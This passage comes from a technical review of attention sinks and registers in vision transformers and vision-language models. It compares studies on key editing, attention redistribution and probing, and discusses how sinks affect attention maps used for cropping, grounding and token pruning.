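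Whether such a model would perform as well is unknown, and Lappe and Giese call for a comparison with models of matched complexity. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* reports a mildly encouraging result for classifiers trained on released models' average patch token and registers, without the class token. For the large DINOv2 model, accuracy was 86.58%, compared with 86.62% using the class token and the average patch token. For the base model, it fell further, from 85.07% to 83.44%. But these networks had a class token in every layer during training, and the classifiers still used registers, so the experiment tests only part of the proposal.

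Removing registers also leaves the network with nowhere to put its surplus attention. A fixed key and value in each attention head could replace them, and Jiang and colleagues restored OpenCLIP's accuracy this way without an extra token. Since the value would be the same for every image, it could not store information about the dog.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, keep the class token but give it its own normalization weights and, in some layers, its own query, key and value maps. It still exchanges information with the patches through attention. They found that the layer normalization before attention already pushes the class token and the patches apart, and argue that the network wastes capacity separating them with shared weights. Using separate weights improved segmentation by up to 2.2 points in a large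 model, with about 8% more parameters.

However, their goal was better patch features, and they did not test whether attention maps match the output under this design. Separate normalization made the class token and the patches less similar after each normalization step, so it could leave the gap that Lappe and Giese measured unchanged or even widen it.

Shi and colleagues come closer to the recommendation with LaSt-ViT, which builds the image summary from selected patches at the end of the network. It smooths the sequence of numbers in each patch token's vector and measures how much each number changes. For each dimension of the summary, it then averages the values from the $K$ patches where that number changed least. Every number in the summary therefore comes from explicitly selected patches, and a map can show how often each patch was selected.

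This satisfies the arithmetic of the patch integration assumption but not its requirement that the features be local. Attention in earlier layers can still carry information about a dog into a patch of grass, and if the method selects that patch, the map will highlight the grass. Shi and colleagues designed the selection to favour objects, on the theory that object tokens vary less across dimensions than background tokens do. How well the map identifies the pixels that mattered therefore depends on whether that theory holds for the image.

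## Attention maps from the answers of vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and writes an answer. A vision encoder, often the vision transformer from CLIP, turns the image into patch tokens. A small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process in the same sequence as the question. Users often plot the attention from an answer token to the image tokens to find out which part of the image the answer came from.

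An attention map from a VLM's answer can change with the question, unlike a class-token map. It leaves out the attention to text, which is often most of the total. Language models also have attention sinks, usually the first token of the prompt. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* examined ten VLMs and found that in seven of them, one such text sink received 49% to 77% of the attention from the question. The map therefore often shows only a minority of the attention, and a few image tokens can receive most of that share.

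### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the language model

In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced attention sinks through LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM with a CLIP encoder. Three to five tokens per image typically left the encoder with norms above 100, while most had norms below 60. As the language model generated its answers, each of these high-norm tokens received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary token. Other image tokens left the encoder with ordinary norms but became sinks inside the language model, where they received 1.27% each.

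The two kinds of sink have large values in different dimensions. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that sinks that form in the language model develop extreme values in the same two dimensions as the first text token. Luo and colleagues found that sinks from the encoder have their large values in three other dimensions. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the projector, which has no residual connection and so spreads the encoder's few very large values over many dimensions. These tokens enter the language model with high norms but without the extreme values that mark a text sink.

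The language model also affects how much attention goes to sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models. According to *Borrowed, Not Seen*, sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, at the layer where they are strongest. Cleaning the encoder may therefore leave some bright spots in the attention maps.

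### A register in the encoder

Jiang and colleagues found that outliers from the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B appeared as bright spots in the language model's attention. They identified 100 register neurons among the encoder's roughly 100,000 and moved their activations to a test-time register, which they did not pass on to the language model. The spots disappeared from their example maps. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and individual scores changed by between −0.5 and +0.8 points.

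The language model never received the register, so it also lost any information about the image that the outliers had contained. The stable scores suggest that the other tokens contained enough information, at least for these benchmarks.

One example shows how a cleaner map can help diagnose a wrong answer. The model was asked about the "man closest to us" and answered incorrectly. With the artifacts gone, the map showed attention on the wrong man, which suggests that the model had picked out the wrong person rather than misjudged the right one. This reading is plausible, but it rests on a single image. The map also averages attention over all layers and heads of the language model, so it can't show whether the attention to that man determined the answer. Covering him and asking again would test this more directly.

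### Removing a sink by editing its key

*Borrowed, Not Seen* examines sinks inside the language model. Its main benchmark, V\*, has 191 questions about small details in large photographs, with a box around each target. The boxes cover only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens. The researchers counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention for image tokens. In seven of the ten models, these sinks received more than 15% of the attention within the image.

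Once the average image key is subtracted, these sinks' keys point in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. This similarity separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven models, whereas vector length worked only in some model families. To test whether the direction causes the attention, the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key. In the four models tested, those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, found the same effect with a token placed before the image. Copying the sink's key to that token raised the attention it received in one model from about 0.02% to at least 3%, while copying the sink's value had almost no effect.

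A sink can therefore be removed by changing one component of its key. If $\hat{u}$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the text sink's key, and $m$ is the median of $k_i \cdot \hat{u}$ over the image tokens, the edit is

$$k'_j = k_j - (k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m)\,\hat{u}$$

If a sink's component in this direction is 8 and the median is 0.5, the edit subtracts 7.5 and leaves the rest of the key unchanged. Using the median instead of zero matters in Pixtral-12B, where most image keys point away from the text sink. Setting the component to zero there only halved the sink's share of attention, because zero was still unusually high.

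The researchers applied the edit in every layer. The table shows the results for the four models that have sinks and whose layers can all attend to the text sink.

| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Images where the brightest token is on the target | Question's attention to the text sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
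| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

The map changed a great deal, but the edited and original models gave the same answer to 94% to 99% of the questions. The attention that the image sinks lost went to the text sink, while attention to the target stayed about the same. This is why the title calls the sinks "borrowed". It calls them "not seen" because their short value vectors pass on very little.

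Softmax explains much of this. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on the text sink, 20% on an image sink, 0.1% on a token on the target and the rest on other tokens. If the image sink is removed, every other weight is divided by 0.8. The text sink already held most of the remaining attention, so it gains 15 of the 20 freed points and rises to 75%, while the target token rises only to 0.125%. On the map, however, the target goes from 0.5% of full brightness to full brightness if no other image token is brighter. The target also had little to gain in heads that put 80% of their image attention on sinks, because those heads gave it only about a tenth of an even share.

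The Gemma-4 models are an exception, because the text sink lies outside the limited attention window in most of their layers. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fit in the window, 37% to 49% of the question's attention in these layers moved to the text before the image, and attention to the brightest image token fell by at least two thirds. Image sinks in Gemma-4 therefore seem to replace a text sink that is outside the window, although shrinking the image also removed detail. Editing these sinks' keys changed the output of the 12-billion-parameter model considerably, as their ordinary-sized values would suggest, and did not clean the map.

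### Redistributing the attention

Kang and colleagues also concluded that sinks that arise in the language model contribute little. When they prevented the text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from attending to these sinks, performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop. However, they drew a different practical conclusion, that the sinks' attention is a surplus that could be redirected to the rest of the image.

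Their method first selects heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image and most of that to ordinary image tokens. In those heads, it takes 60% of the attention that all sinks receive and divides it among the ordinary image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a general question-answering benchmark, and from 50.0% to 53.7% on VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people. All six models tested improved on every benchmark.

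But "all sinks" includes the text sink, which probably supplies most of the redistributed attention. Suppose a selected head gives 50% of its attention to the text sink, 2% to image sinks and 30% to ordinary image tokens. The method moves 60% of the 52% on sinks, or 31.2 percentage points, and 30 of these come from the text sink. The share on ordinary image tokens roughly doubles, to 61.2%. The gains therefore suggest that these models benefit from more attention to the image, but they are weak evidence that attention to image sinks was misplaced.

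*Borrowed, Not Seen* also tested redistribution, but moved only the attention on image sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the target rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed flat. This does not refute the gains of Kang and colleagues, because the two studies used different models, chose heads differently and took attention from different sets of tokens. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero. *Borrowed, Not Seen* also redistributed attention in every head but found no such damage, possibly because the text sink kept its attention.

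The key edit gives a cleaner attention map of nearly the same computation, but redistribution changes the information the model takes from the image, so a map drawn afterwards explains the altered model.

### Sinks that contain information about the image

Luo and colleagues argue that sinks that arise in the vision encoder are useful. They trained linear probes on the average of an image's sinks and, for comparison, on the average of five other tokens chosen at random. With CLIP, the probes on sinks identified the main object in 86.5% of images, compared with 51.2% for the probes on other tokens. For the brightness of the scene, the figures were 65.3% and 36.1%. The probes on sinks were barely better at locating the object's quadrant, at 31.0% against 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

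They then gave the language model either only the sinks or only the other image tokens. The sinks alone worked well for questions that needed an overall impression of a simple image. Removing the sinks improved the results for questions about details in complex images. Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the language model can use what the sinks contain. It doesn't show how much the model relies on them when it has all the tokens.

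*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. It reports that the average encoder-born sink had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images, and that the language model largely ignored these tokens. Removing both kinds of sink at the language model's input left the average benchmark score almost unchanged, at 52.8 compared with 52.7. The attention that had gone to sinks born in the language model moved to text sinks in the prompt, as in *Borrowed, Not Seen*.

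As with registers, these tokens could still contain image content despite their high similarity and the stable score after their removal. The probes by Luo and colleagues are better evidence of what the tokens contain, while the removal tests are better evidence of whether the model needs them. The studies seem to conflict on how much the language model attends to sinks that originate in the encoder. One possible reason is that *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* selected tokens by their norms in CLIP's last layer, whereas LLaVA uses the second-to-last layer, where different tokens may have high norms.

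Choi and colleagues, however, found scene information in both kinds of sink. On computer-generated scenes of simple objects, probes on either kind predicted the number of objects better than probes on ordinary tokens. This is compatible with sinks being "not seen", because a token's vector can encode the number of objects while its value vector passes on almost none of that information.

It is also unclear whether *Borrowed, Not Seen* and Luo and colleagues studied comparable tokens. Encoder-born sinks in LLaVA received on average about seven times as much attention as ordinary tokens. This is far below the 100-fold cutoff in *Borrowed, Not Seen*, although the ratio could be much higher in single layers. Comparing the keys of LLaVA's encoder-born sinks with the text sink's key would help show whether the "borrowed" explanation applies to them.

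### Cropping, grounding and pruning

Artifacts cause practical problems when software uses the map to choose part of an image. *Borrowed, Not Seen* tested this by giving a model a closer view of a detail when it first became uncertain during its reasoning. The software cropped the window with the most attention, a third of the image's width and height, and added it to the prompt at higher resolution. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the original map contained the centre of the target 22% of the time, compared with 90% for the cleaned map. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 8% and 89%. Cleaning the map did not help models without strong sinks.

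The effect on accuracy was smaller. Across 28 model-benchmark combinations, a second look raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the original. Qwen3-VL-8B improved by 2.1 points on V\* even when most of its crops missed the target. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra image or the interruption, and a randomly placed crop would be a useful control.

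For grounding (finding the image region that a phrase refers to), the choice of layer can matter as much as the cleaning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest token never fell on the target at the layer where sinks were strongest, but at the best layer it fell on the target in 80% of images without any editing. *SAGE* (2026) found that early and late layers concentrate on nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. A map averaged over all layers mixes these two patterns. A simple way to check for sinks is to redraw the map with an unrelated question, since spots that stay in place are probably sinks.

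Hiding the brightest tokens after drawing the map is a poor substitute for editing the keys. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-4B, hiding every token above the 100-fold cutoff improved target-finding less than half as much as editing the keys did. In the three models without strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the tokens above the cutoff were on the target, so hiding them removed correct highlights from the map.

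Sinks affect token pruning much less. Pruning saves computation by dropping the image tokens that receive the least attention. A V\* image has about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, and only about four are sinks. If pruning keeps a quarter of the tokens, it wastes about four of those 825 places on sinks. Accuracy was 73% whether the researchers ranked the tokens by the original map or the cleaned one.

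Even a cleaned map can contain some of this bias. Zhu and colleagues found that the keys of ordinary image tokens also have small components along the text sink's key, and that, on average, strengthening a positive component increases the attention a token receives. When they reduced this component in all keys, average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B but by only 0.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Borrowed, Not Seen* edits only keys that are strongly aligned with the text sink, so tokens with weaker alignment can still appear somewhat brighter than their relevance to the question justifies. In the late layers of the paper's edited models, the brightest token still fell on the edge of the image several times more often than expected by chance.
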